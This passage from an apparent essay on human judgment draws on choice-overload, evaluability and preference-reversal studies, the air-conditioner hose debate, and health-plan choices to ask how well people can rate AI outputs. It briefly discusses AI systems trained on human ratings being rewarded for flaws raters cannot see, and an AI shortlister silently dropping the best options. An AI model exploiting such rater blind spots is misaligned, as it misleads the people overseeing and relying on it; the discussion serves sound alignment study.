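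A smaller set of options can also lead to better choices but lower satisfaction. *Personalizing product sets to individual health priorities* (2025) gave some American adults a smaller set of food products, chosen to suit their health priorities. Their hypothetical choices became healthier, which was the researchers' standard for a better choice, but they were less satisfied and more often chose "None of these". Satisfaction and whether people choose anything are usual measures of choice overload, and the smaller set did worse on both.

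A shop loses a sale when a customer walks away from 24 jams, but a reviewer who approves none of 24 AI-written plans has only lost time. A reviewer who confidently approves the wrong plan is more dangerous, yet that choice would look like a success in a satisfaction survey.

There is some evidence that accuracy suffers too. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) notes that people respond more slowly and choose more randomly when they have more options. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite experiments in which people made less informed decisions when they had more information to process, but the amount of information depended more on the number of attributes than on the number of options. Also, random choices among snacks don't show how far accuracy would fall when people choose among research plans.

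### How much accuracy a longer list can cost

The simple model of selecting can tell us how large the fall would have to be. The gain over a random pick is proportional to judging accuracy times k(n), and k is 1.27 for 6 options and 1.95 for 24. If r₆ and r₂₄ are the person's accuracy with each set, the larger set gives a better pick when

r₂₄ × 1.95 > r₆ × 1.27

Dividing both sides by 1.95 gives r₂₄ > 0.65 × r₆. The larger set therefore gives a better pick unless judging accuracy falls by more than about 35%.

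The report drafts in the earlier example had a mean quality of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A person with an accuracy of 0.5 can expect to choose a draft with a quality of 66.3 from six drafts and 69.7 from 24. If their accuracy drops to 0.4 with 24 drafts, they can still expect 67.8. If it drops to 0.3, they can expect 65.8, slightly less than with six.

A 35% fall in accuracy is large, but the effort of reading may outweigh the benefit of extra drafts before accuracy falls that far. If reading each draft takes away half a point, six drafts take away 3 points and 24 take away 12. The person then ends up with 63.3 points from six drafts and 57.7 from 24, even if their accuracy doesn't fall. A perfect judge would gain 6.8 points from the extra 18 drafts but lose 9 by reading them. For a person with an accuracy of 0.5, the extra drafts are worth reading only if each takes away less than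 about 0.19 points. Reading a report carefully would take away more than that, though glancing at a jar of jam might not.

People don't have to read every draft. Someone who ignores 18 of the 24 drafts at random does as well as someone who was given six. A longer list makes the pick worse only if people give each option too little attention or use a bad shortcut. Scheibehenne and colleagues describe some common shortcuts, such as taking the first option that is good enough or discarding every option that lacks an essential feature. The second shortcut requires people to specify a small part of what they want, and it works well if they name the right feature.

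The choice-overload experiments rarely have a correct answer to compare the choices with, so they don't show whether accuracy falls by 35% between 6 and 24 options. A later section describes an experiment on health plans that did measure accuracy, with four and eight options.

### Letting an AI shorten the list

A person who doesn't want to read 24 drafts could ask an AI system to pick the best six. In the model, the benefit depends on how well the AI judges the drafts and whether it makes the same mistakes as the person. In the table, the person's accuracy is set at 0.5 however many drafts they read, and the AI's work is not counted.

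| What the person reads | Expected quality of the pick | Minus the cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 drafts | 69.7 | 57.7 |
| Six drafts that the AI picked at random | 66.3 | 63.3 |
| Six drafts from an AI that judges exactly as the person does, mistakes included | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| Six drafts from an equally accurate AI with unrelated mistakes | about 71 | about 68 |

Even an AI that picks no better than random leaves the person no worse off here than if they had been given six drafts in the first place. An AI whose blind spots differ from the person's helps most, because it removes some of the bad drafts that would have fooled them. But the table leaves out an AI whose judgments are worse than random, for example one that consistently drops the unconventional drafts when those are the best. The person would be unlikely to notice, since they never see the 18 drafts it removed.

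AI systems also have trouble with long lists. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave language models questions with one correct answer among 5 to 160 candidates. The tasks included answering questions from text and diagnosing patients from hospital records. Accuracy fell in every task and model family as the number of candidates grew. Step-by-step reasoning often improved the models' answers but did not stop the decline.

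Part of this decline would occur even if the models judged just as well on longer lists. A random guess is right one time in five with 5 candidates and one time in 160 with 160. In the model of selecting, too, a judge with constant accuracy becomes less likely to find the single best option as the list grows, even though the average quality of the pick rises.

But Lin and colleagues also found real errors of judgment. The models favoured candidates near the start of the list, and the further down the correct answer was, the less likely they were to choose it. The length of the text didn't fully explain the problem. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text hardly affected one model's accuracy on the question-answering task, but lowered it by up to 8.5 percentage points on the medical one.

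The researchers then had a model choose within small groups of candidates and compare the winners. With 160 candidates, this raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both tasks. Shuffling the list several times and combining the answers helped about as much. Since the model and the candidates were the same, those 20 points must have been lost because of how the model handled the single long list. Most of the models in the study were open, and the researchers tested these remedies on a small model from 2024. Accuracy also declined in a strong closed model, but the size of the decline varied, so the best current systems may lose less.

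Anyone using an AI to make a shortlist can apply the same remedies, though they take more computation. A similar approach may help people. Misuraca and colleagues describe an experiment in which sorting a large set of options into categories reduced choice overload, even when the categories had meaningless labels such as "A" and "B".

A shortlist can also change what people end up with. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI agent makes the whole choice. They had a language model pick one page from each of many pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 American users already followed. Its choices were more popular, and so less distinctive, than a random pick from the same pairs. The difference was 0.21 standard deviations for a generic agent and 0.08 for one given a description of the user.

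In a second experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. A generic agent choosing from the same catalogue made less distinctive choices than the people did, by 2.2 standard deviations. A personalised agent, which had a 20-line summary of the person based on their ChatGPT history, made more distinctive choices than the person did. Its choices covered a narrower range of psychological tastes, while the generic agent's choices were more varied than people's. So generic agents made people's choices more alike in both experiments, but personalised agents did so only in the first.

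Matz and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' choices were worse. Films are popular partly because many people like them, so a person with ordinary tastes may lose nothing from a generic shortlist. A person with unusual tastes has more to lose, because the shortlist leaves out the films they would have picked.

The experiment also tested sorting, a milder intervention than a shortlist. Some people saw all 150 titles in random order, and others saw all 150 sorted by an AI. Sorting made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. This suggests that an AI affects the result much less by sorting a list than by making the choice, although the person still has a long list to look through.

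Personalising the agent did not always make it reflect the person. People who made unusual choices were generally no more likely to get unusual choices from an agent that had only the 20-line summary. Agents that had seen which films or books the person picked matched these differences between people better, especially when the agents chose all the items at once. But they also narrowed each person's range of choices more than agents working from the summary.

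## The two dictionaries: features that cannot be judged alone

Shoppers at the jam stall could judge all their options side by side, which psychologists call joint evaluation. People often have to judge one option by itself, such as the only dictionary in a second-hand bookshop or a single draft from an AI system. This is called separate evaluation. People can prefer one of two options in separate evaluation and the other in joint evaluation.

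Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a used music dictionary, for which they planned to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, and they all wrote down the most they would pay. Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, an essay on these experiments, gives the average prices:

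| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered $8 more for the larger one, while those who saw only one offered $4 more if it was the smaller, intact one. The $4 difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.1). The reversal is much more certain (p < 0.001) because it depends on the full $12 swing between the two groups. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that comparing the dictionaries changed what students would pay, but weak evidence that shoppers who can't compare them would pay more for the smaller one.

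### Why a torn cover can outweigh 10,000 entries

Most students didn't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Hsee argues that when people can't tell whether a value is good, they give more weight to features they can judge. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore bases the price mainly on its cover, while a student who sees both learns that one has twice as many entries as the other and gives the number of entries more weight.

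A rough calculation shows how this could produce the prices in the table. Suppose a torn cover lowers the price by $4 in both conditions, and students who see only one dictionary ignore the number of entries. For students who see both, the extra 10,000 entries must then add $12, which leaves the $8 difference after subtracting $4 for the torn cover.

Evaluability is how well a person can tell whether a given value of a feature is good or bad. People can understand a number and still be unable to evaluate it. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night. The traveller knows what a dollar is worth, but can't tell whether the room is cheap without knowing what hotels in that country usually charge.

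In a second experiment, Hsee measured evaluability directly. He asked 112 students how much they would pay a programmer who had to use a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate also rated how clear an idea they had of what each number meant, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The average rating was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience.

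As Hsee expected, students who saw only one candidate relied on the grades. They offered $32,700 to the candidate with high grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200, respectively. This time the preference in separate evaluation was clear, while the smaller difference in joint evaluation could have been due to chance.

Another possible explanation for the results of these two experiments is that comparing options makes people give more weight to whichever feature they consider most important. Hsee tested this in two further experiments by changing what people knew about a feature without changing the feature itself.

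In the first, 98 students put prices on televisions. One had a clarity rating of 90 and a warranty rating of 9, and the other had ratings of 40 and 18. At first the students knew only that higher numbers were better, so they couldn't evaluate either number alone, and there was no reversal. Then Hsee told them that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months. Students who saw both televisions still offered more for the clearer picture, but those who saw only one now tended to offer more for the longer warranty, so the preference reversed. However, the same students answered both times, so some may have paid attention to the warranty because Hsee had just explained it.

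The last experiment avoided this problem by giving different information to different students. It used two CD players that could hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All 202 students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Some also learned that most players on the market had a distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. The average prices were:

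| What students knew about distortion | What they saw | 5 discs, 0.003% | 20 discs, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | One player | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better | Both players | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | One player | $222 | $177 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Both players | $222 | $186 |

Students who knew the distortion range preferred the player with less distortion whether they saw one player or both. Without the range, seeing one player instead of both reversed the preference. Knowing the range therefore had much the same effect as seeing the other player, although students still felt unsure about distortion, and their average evaluability rating for it rose only from 1.98 to 2.53. The idea that comparison favours the most important feature can't easily explain this result, because the range made distortion easier to judge but no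 more important.

### What a judge needs to know about a number

Hsee and colleagues then measured how much different kinds of background information help. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant called Jane from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Each student saw one score for Jane on an invented exam and learned that the exam was a good measure of potential to succeed in college. If the students judged well, those who saw higher scores should have given her higher ratings.

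| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew only that higher was better gave almost the same rating to the worst and best possible scores. Those who knew the average could tell good scores from bad ones but made little distinction among the good scores or among the bad ones. Only students who knew the range gave significantly different ratings to all four scores.

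The same problem affects more serious judgments. Hsee and colleagues describe a survey that asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) offers a related explanation. People who value something by feeling respond to whether it is present but hardly to how much of it there is, and the amount matters more when they calculate.

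Unreadable features can also make judging accuracy, r, fall below zero. Suppose that quality depends on two features with the same spread, and that the one people can't read counts three times as much as the one they can. If judges go only by the readable feature, their accuracy is

r = (1 + 3c) / √(10 + 6c)

where c is the correlation between the two features. If the features are unrelated, c is 0 and r is 0.32, so the judges still do better than chance. But features often trade off against each other. A publisher with a fixed budget, for example, can spend more on the binding only by spending less on the entries. If c is −0.5, r is −0.19. In the simple model of selecting, taking the highest rated of four options would then give a worse result than picking at random, by about 0.19 standard deviations.

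### When less looks better

In the dictionary experiment, a student could reasonably prefer an intact cover to more entries. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) ruled out this justification by using a dominated option, one that is worse than another available option whatever happens. He asked 104 students how much they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 plates and bowls, all in good condition. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups (two broken) and eight saucers (seven broken), so it had seven more usable pieces.

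Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 if it was the smaller one and $23.25 if it was the larger. Those who saw both offered $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger. Students who saw only one set could easily see if it was incomplete, but they didn't know whether 31 usable pieces was a lot. Hsee notes that they did not knowingly prefer the worse set, since none of them knew about the other one.

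Hsee found the same pattern with ice cream. Students who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup, but $1.66 for 8 ounces in an underfilled large cup. Those who saw both servings offered more for the larger one. He expected people who work in the ice cream business to be less influenced by how full the cup was, because they know what 8 ounces is worth.

Experience seems to reduce these reversals but not eliminate them. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes research in which baseball card traders valued ten valuable cards, either alone or with three less valuable ones. In separate evaluation, inexperienced traders offered more for the ten cards alone. Experienced traders also showed a reversal, but a weaker one.

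Another of Hsee's 1998 experiments shows that knowing the range can also mislead people. Students imagined that a friend had given them either a $55 coat from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500, or a $45 scarf from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50. They rated the friend who gave the cheaper scarf as more generous, at 5.63 out of 6 against 5.00. The ranges showed where each gift stood among the shop's coats or scarves, but generosity depends on what the friend spent. In the CD player experiment, by contrast, the students had learned the range for the whole market, which included both players.

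Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the gift, ice cream and dinnerware experiments with 403 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. In all three experiments, people who saw only the lesser option again valued it more than people who saw only the better option valued theirs. The effects were 0.99 standard deviations for the gifts, 0.32 for the ice cream and 0.76 for the dinnerware.

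Comparing the options helped less than it had in 1998. People preferred the larger serving of ice cream less strongly than in the original study. When they saw both dinnerware sets together, their preference for the larger one, which had seven extra pieces, was only 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

This result also makes the original finding harder to interpret. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the summary of a conference talk about the replication, treats joint evaluation as the control, which should confirm that people want the larger set when they can see that it contains more. If they don't, some of them may dislike owning a set with broken pieces, or not want to throw the pieces away. Paying less for such a set would then be a preference rather than a mistake.

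### Should people always compare?

Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is usually better, because it makes trade-offs clear and helps people notice when one option is worse in every way. They also cite a study in which people recalled one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The two decisions differed most in whether people had considered alternatives. This is weak support, since people may remember their thinking as more careful when they like the result.

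But people usually compare options when they choose and then live with only one. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shop with two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price. One pair looks ugly but sounds slightly better. In the shop, customers can switch between the two and hear the difference, so many buy the ugly pair. At home they have nothing to compare the sound with, but they see the ugly speakers every day.

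When people compare options, they overestimate how much the differences between them will matter later, which psychologists call distinction bias. Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang proposed this in 2004, and Anvari and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of their experiments. In one, people predicted how happy they would be after selling different numbers of books. Those who compared the numbers expected a larger difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 books, or between 160 and 240, than people who considered only one number. They did not exaggerate differences in kind, such as between selling no books and selling some. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed, although the book experiment reproduced the original result.

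Distinction bias casts some doubt on the CD player experiment as well. When students saw the 20-disc player alone, those who had learned the usual range of distortion offered $79 less for it than those who had not. Their judgments had become consistent, but Conversable Economist points out that most people don't know whether they would hear the difference in distortion. If the students wouldn't hear it, those who didn't know the range may have made the better choice by offering more for a player that held 15 extra discs.

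Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable. When people judge an option alone, they may ignore an important feature because they can't evaluate it. When they compare options side by side, they may give too much weight to an unimportant feature because the contrast is clear. Sellers can exploit either weakness. To sell a product alone, a seller shows the good features that buyers can evaluate and describes the bad ones in units they don't understand. To sell it next to a rival, the seller emphasizes a feature on which the product is easily seen to be better, whether or not the difference matters in buyers' lives.

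Sunstein therefore thinks the right method depends on the goal. Hsee similarly says that joint evaluation is better for finding the option with the highest objective quality, but that separate evaluation may better predict how much people will enjoy what they get. In his example, a novelist asks a critic to choose between two versions of a book. The critic reads both, but readers will see only one, so the critic may recommend the version readers would enjoy less.

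Comparing options also can't help people judge a feature that none of the options shows. Some flaws stay hidden even after purchase, as with the portable air conditioner in the next section.

### Preferences that people form while choosing

Standard theories of choice assume that people already have stable preferences, so asking about them in different ways should give the same answer. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced the first systematic evidence against this around 1970, using gambles. Later researchers concluded that people partly construct their preferences when asked, using whatever information and comparisons are available.

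Read the Sequences describes an experiment by Slovic and colleagues with two gambles. One offered a 29 in 36 chance of winning $2, worth $1.61 on average. The other offered a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9, worth $1.75. When asked to price the gambles, people valued the first at $1.25 and the second at $2.11. When asked to rate how attractive they were, people preferred the first, rating it 13.2 and the second 7.5. They had a reason to answer carefully, because two gambles would be chosen at random and they would play the one they had priced or rated higher.

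Slovic and colleagues then made the second gamble worse by adding a five-cent loss for players who didn't win the $9. The chance of winning stayed at 7 in 36. In a new experiment, people gave the original gamble an average rating of 9.4 and the worse one 14.9. Only 33% of one group preferred the original gamble to a certain $2, but 61% of another group preferred the worse one. People probably found it hard to judge whether $9 was a good prize until they could compare it with a five-cent loss.

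Specifying what you want before you see any options has the same problem. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and others about hiring an engineer. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and Candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people who chose between them took A. Other people saw the same candidates with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Their answers typically implied that B was better.

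People who fill in the missing score are specifying what they want, because they state how many points of one skill are worth a point of the other. An employer using a scoring rule based on those answers would hire the candidate whom most people turned down when they chose directly. The experiment shows that a written rule doesn't necessarily reflect what people want more accurately than their choices do, though it can't show which group was right.

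People start with some preferences, however. Nearly everyone wants more ice cream and fewer broken cups, and the students who compared CD players agreed that less distortion was better. In these experiments, people were mostly unsure what an unfamiliar amount was worth, or how much of one feature they would give up for another. People who know a subject well have less to work out, which fits the chocolate experiment in the previous section, where people who already had an ideal chocolate in mind coped better with a large selection. For everyone else, learning what values are normal should help with both judging options and specifying what they want, since a person who doesn't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot can't sensibly demand 15,000 either.

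These findings suggest that people will make different mistakes when they rate a single AI answer than when they compare two. Someone who reads one answer to a medical question can easily tell whether it is fluent and well organised, but may not know whether the four side effects it lists are most of the important ones or only a few. The closest evidence is from studies of teaching, mentioned by Hsee and colleagues, in which students rated slick lecturers who presented little substance above duller ones who covered the material in depth. The researcher who reviewed those studies predicted that students would notice the difference in content if they compared lectures. Likewise, someone who compares two AI answers, as people compared clips of the backflip, may notice that one includes a serious side effect missing from the other. But they may also give too much weight to small differences in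 tone or length that a user who sees only one answer would never notice. And if both answers leave out the same side effect, comparing them won't reveal it.

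## The portable air conditioner: a flaw that buyers may never notice

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike points out that buyers can judge smartphones well. They can compare memory, battery life and how nice the phones are to hold, and reviews on Amazon and YouTube help. Nutritional supplements are his exception, because buyers can hardly judge them at all. Many don't have the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, and some contain harmful contaminants. Finding this out takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel.

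Economists classify qualities like these by when the buyer learns about them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which people can check before they buy, from experience qualities, which they discover in use. A phone's screen size is a search quality, and its battery life is mostly an experience quality. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after buying without costly extra information. One of their examples was appendix removal, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

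Reviews work well for experience qualities, since owners who are disappointed with a battery can warn others. They help much less with credence qualities. If no reviewer can measure the dose in a pill, reading more reviews won't help buyers learn what it is.

### The dispute over the second hose

Wentworth's *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives a household example of a hidden flaw. When Wentworth searched Amazon for air conditioners, the top-rated new one was a portable machine with a single hose. It had 4.7 out of five stars, and only four of its 104 reviews were one-star.

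A single-hose machine uses air from the room to carry heat out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks into the home to replace it. A two-hose machine uses outdoor air instead, so the cooled air stays in the room.

Wentworth saw no review that mentioned the warm air leaking in. He argued that owners feel the cold air in front of the air conditioner and don't blame the machine when the rest of the home stays hot. A second hose would add at most $20 to a machine costing $300 to $500, so he thought few people would choose a single-hose model if they understood the problem.

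The number of hoses is visible in the product photo, so this flaw is a search quality for buyers who know the physics, but it may be a credence quality for others. Those other buyers have a harder time than the students who priced music dictionaries, because the students knew that the number of entries mattered.

Wentworth used the air conditioner to argue that people who train an AI system on their own ratings will reward flaws they can't see. He expected that more time would not help, just as owners don't start noticing the warm air after a few years. He admitted that he had picked a favourable example, so being right about it would do little to prove his general view, while being wrong would count against it.

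Christiano disputed both the size of the effect and its cause. He pointed out that the air leaving through the hose is much hotter than the air outdoors, so the machine still removes more heat than leaks back in. He estimated the loss as

share of cooling lost = (outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside)

where each term is a temperature. Air blown out of the window removes heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. The same amount of outdoor air then comes in, and it brings back heat in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is than the room. If the machine cools a room to 80°F on a 90°F day and its exhaust is 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20%.

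Christiano thought the real loss was 25–30%, but that buyers were misled by much less, perhaps 10%. People judge an air conditioner mainly by how cool they and the room feel, which already reflects most of the loss. He also thought many buyers reasonably preferred the convenience of a single hose.

### A test with a cardboard hose

Wentworth owned a single-hose machine and decided to test it with a second hose made of cardboard. He first published his plan in *Preregistration* (Wentworth, 2022). He would run the machine in a roughly 250-square-foot bedroom until the temperature settled, then measure how much cooler the room was than the outdoors.

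He was about 90% confident that two hoses would make this difference at least 50% larger, and his best guess was that they would double it. Christiano estimated that the machine loses 25–30% of its cooling, which implied that eliminating the loss would increase the difference by 33–43%.

*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (Wentworth, 2022) reports how much cooler the room was than the outdoors:

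| | One hose | Two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Machine off | 13.1°F | 13.1°F | none |

Both men's predictions were wrong, but the measure was also flawed. In the last row, the bedroom was 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors with the machine off, so most of the difference in the other rows was not due to either hose. Wentworth suspected that cooler neighbouring rooms were keeping the bedroom cool, or that the room warmed up too slowly for the test.

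He then compared the indoor temperatures directly. On high fan, the room was 2.6°F cooler with one hose than with the machine off, and 5.1°F cooler with two. By this measure, the second hose doubled the cooling, as he had predicted.

A commenter found a problem with this analysis. Wentworth had run the test with the machine off in the evening, when it was 82°F outside, but the other tests at 85–88°F. Without cooling, the room would probably have been warmer on the hotter afternoon, so the machine probably cooled it more in both modes than the analysis showed. Adding the same amount to 2.6 and 5.1 reduces their ratio. If we instead subtract 13.1°F from each figure in the table, the machine cools the room by 5.6°F with one hose and 9.1°F with two on high fan. Two hoses therefore cool the room about 60% more than one on high fan, and about 30% more on low fan.

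The same few readings therefore support an advantage of 19%, 60% or 100% on high fan, depending on what the room would have been like without the machine. Another commenter, who had done similar experiments, said a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in heating or cooling. Each test should have lasted longer than that, not the hour or so Wentworth allowed.

Christiano's formula gave Wentworth some support. With one hose, the exhaust was only 98–100°F, far below the 130°F Christiano had assumed. With the room at 66.3°F and the outdoors at 85°F, the formula gives a loss of about 57%, so the machine would cool about 2.3 times as well with two hoses.

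But an engineer pointed out that the formula ignored how air normally leaks through a building, and Christiano accepted that allowing for this roughly halved the loss. This oversight happened to cancel out his other error, so he kept his estimate of 25–30%. He later raised it to 35–40% because outdoor air also brings in moisture, which the machine uses energy to remove. That would give two hoses an advantage of 54–67%.

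Christiano thought he would have found the engineer's point himself within a few hours, and he related the episode to his view that judging is easier than producing. He had missed the point when building the formula but recognised it once someone explained it. He had made a similar argument about security holes in the dispute over halting programs.

Wentworth concluded that a measure will usually fail to capture what its designer wants, especially at the first attempt. He had chosen the outcome he cared about as an owner, published his plan and answered readers' questions about the hose and the thermometers. He had also planned to air out the apartment so that the machine wouldn't draw in a neighbour's cooled air. The measure still failed, and he could tell only because he had taken readings with the machine off, which an owner who runs it on every hot day wouldn't have.

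Changing the analysis after seeing the data is risky because people tend to stop looking once they find the answer they expected. Wentworth thought he was right to do it but told readers to be suspicious.

### Official ratings and laboratory tests

Buyers can specify a cooling capacity and rely on an official rating instead of doing their own experiments, but the people who design the rating face the same problem of choosing a good measure. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products* (2014) explains that a single-hose machine gets rid of its heat using cool air from the room, so a test that ignores the air that comes in to replace it can make the machine look more efficient than a two-hose one with similar parts. The department also cites a Consumer Reports guide, according to which portable machines in a field study delivered only half their rated cooling.

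The rating the department adopted in 2016 does count the incoming air, but mostly in mild weather. Wentworth found that 80% of the weight goes to a test with 83°F outdoors and 80°F indoors, and 20% to a test with 95°F outdoors. With an exhaust of 130°F, Christiano's original formula gives losses of 6% and 30% in these tests, for a weighted average of 11%. That is about half the 20% loss it gives for cooling a room to 80°F on a 90°F day. Christiano agreed that the rating was too generous to single-hose machines.

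In 2023 the Department of Energy established a test with "more representative measures" of cooling and energy use. But manufacturers don't have to use it until new efficiency standards based on it take effect, according to the department's *Energy Conservation Program* (2023).

Professional reviewers have made mistakes too. The review site Wirecutter compared the same machine with one hose and with two and found little difference, but it measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine.

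More recent laboratory tests give a better idea of the gap. The testing company RTINGS.com bought and measured several portable air conditioners, including the two pairs compared in *Midea Duo MAP12S1TBL vs LG DUAL Inverter LP1419IVSM* (RTINGS.com, 2026) and *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT vs Whynter Elite ARC-122DS* (RTINGS.com, 2026). Capacity is in BTU (a unit of heat) per hour, and efficiency is the heat removed per watt-hour of electricity.

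| Machine | Hoses | Advertised capacity | Measured capacity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midea Duo | 2 | 10,000 | 6,691 | 5.7 |
| LG DUAL Inverter | 1 | 10,000 | 4,064 | 3.1 |
| Whynter Elite | 2 | 7,000 | 4,933 | 4.3 |
| Black+Decker | 1 | 6,000 | 3,852 | 3.0 |

The Midea cooled 65% more than the LG and was 84% more efficient. The Whynter cooled 28% more than the Black+Decker and was 43% more efficient, although RTINGS tested these two with different versions of its method and called them "pretty evenly matched" overall.

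These results make it hard to argue that the second hose is a trivial detail, but they don't settle the dispute, because the machines in each pair differ in more than the number of hoses. Neither pair shows the doubling in cooling that Wentworth expected, and the larger gap is close to Christiano's revised estimate.

A buyer who specified 10,000 BTU per hour would have considered the Midea and the LG equal, but a buyer who specified two hoses would have got the stronger machine in both pairs. That specification is easy to write, though someone has to know enough physics to think of it. Part of the shortfall from the advertised capacities may arise because RTINGS's figures for the Midea and the LG leave out the heat removed by condensing moisture.

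### Did the buyers make a mistake?

Several commenters argued that even a large loss of efficiency would not make single-hose machines a bad purchase. In Wentworth's test, the machine cooled the bedroom to about 66°F with one hose, which is colder than many people want. Those people would have gained little from a second hose that made the room even colder. But the room was already 68.9°F with the machine off, so the test doesn't show how well a single-hose machine cools a hot room.

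Others said that Wentworth had underestimated the cost. A second hose may require more ducting inside the machine, a larger window fitting and another fan, which adds noise. A commenter who had shipped products objected that companies reject many cheap improvements because of packaging, parts or prices. Wentworth replied that the company could ship the hose separately, and that even a $40 cost would be small compared with the benefit.

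Price alone may not justify a single hose either. The engineer who corrected Christiano's formula supposed that a second hose added $30 to the price of a $200 machine and increased its cooling by 25%. The price would rise by only 15%, so a buyer could get the same cooling for less money from a smaller two-hose machine. This calculation assumes that smaller machines are proportionally cheaper, and it leaves out convenience.

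One commenter found that only 3 of the 694 portable models at a large Dutch online shop had two hoses. They took this as evidence that the market gives buyers what they need, since the Netherlands has few hot days and efficiency hardly matters there. But the shop would stock the same machines if its customers didn't know what the second hose was for, so sales and star ratings don't show whether buyers accept the flaw or don't notice it.

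A better test would be to tell buyers about the loss and see whether they still choose a single-hose machine. The discussion included only anecdotes about this. One commenter knew about the problem but bought a single-hose machine anyway because it was much cheaper, they had to move it and reconnect the hose every day, and they wanted it quickly in the hot weather.

Another bought an efficient window unit only because it was quiet, expecting the claimed energy savings to be exaggerated. It cut their electricity bill by more than $15 a month, and they wrote that they would have given efficiency more weight if they had known. They could see the saving because they had bills from an old machine to compare with the new ones.

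## Employee health plans: choosing among options that need calculation

People who choose a health plan usually have every number they need, but they have to do some arithmetic before the numbers are useful. American plans charge a premium, which comes out of an employee's pay whether or not they get ill. Most also have a deductible, the amount the employee pays for treatment each year before the insurer starts to contribute. Whether a lower deductible is worth buying depends on how much it adds to the premium.

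Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2015), in *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?*, studied a large American company that replaced its three health plans in 2010 with a "build your own" system. Employees chose one of four deductibles, one of three limits on what they might pay beyond the deductible, one of two rates for sharing bills with the insurer, and one of two sets of fees for seeing a doctor. The 48 possible plans came from the same insurer and were otherwise identical. The analysis covers the 23,894 employees who insured only themselves.

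### Plans that could only lose money

Lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $750 added $528 a year to the premium, on average across the menu, but could save an employee at most $250. Employees who chose the lower deductible therefore lost at least $278 if they had large medical bills, and the whole $528 if they had none. This makes the $750 plan a dominated option, like the dinnerware set with fewer usable pieces. Of the 36 plans with a deductible below $1,000, 35 were dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a $1,000 deductible.

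Dominated options let researchers measure the quality of a choice without knowing what the person wants. Insurance choices are usually hard to grade, because someone who is cautious or expects to be ill may sensibly pay for more cover. But paying $528 for something worth at most $250 isn't sensible, however cautious people are about money or however ill they expect to be.

At this company, 61% of employees chose a dominated plan. The figure falls to 55% after allowing for tax, because employees generally pay premiums out of untaxed income. Picking from the 48 plans at random would have put 73% in a dominated one, so employees did only a little better than random. Those in dominated plans lost an average of $372 a year. Lower earners made the mistake more often, with 63% of employees earning less than about $40,000 choosing a dominated plan, compared with 38% of those earning more.

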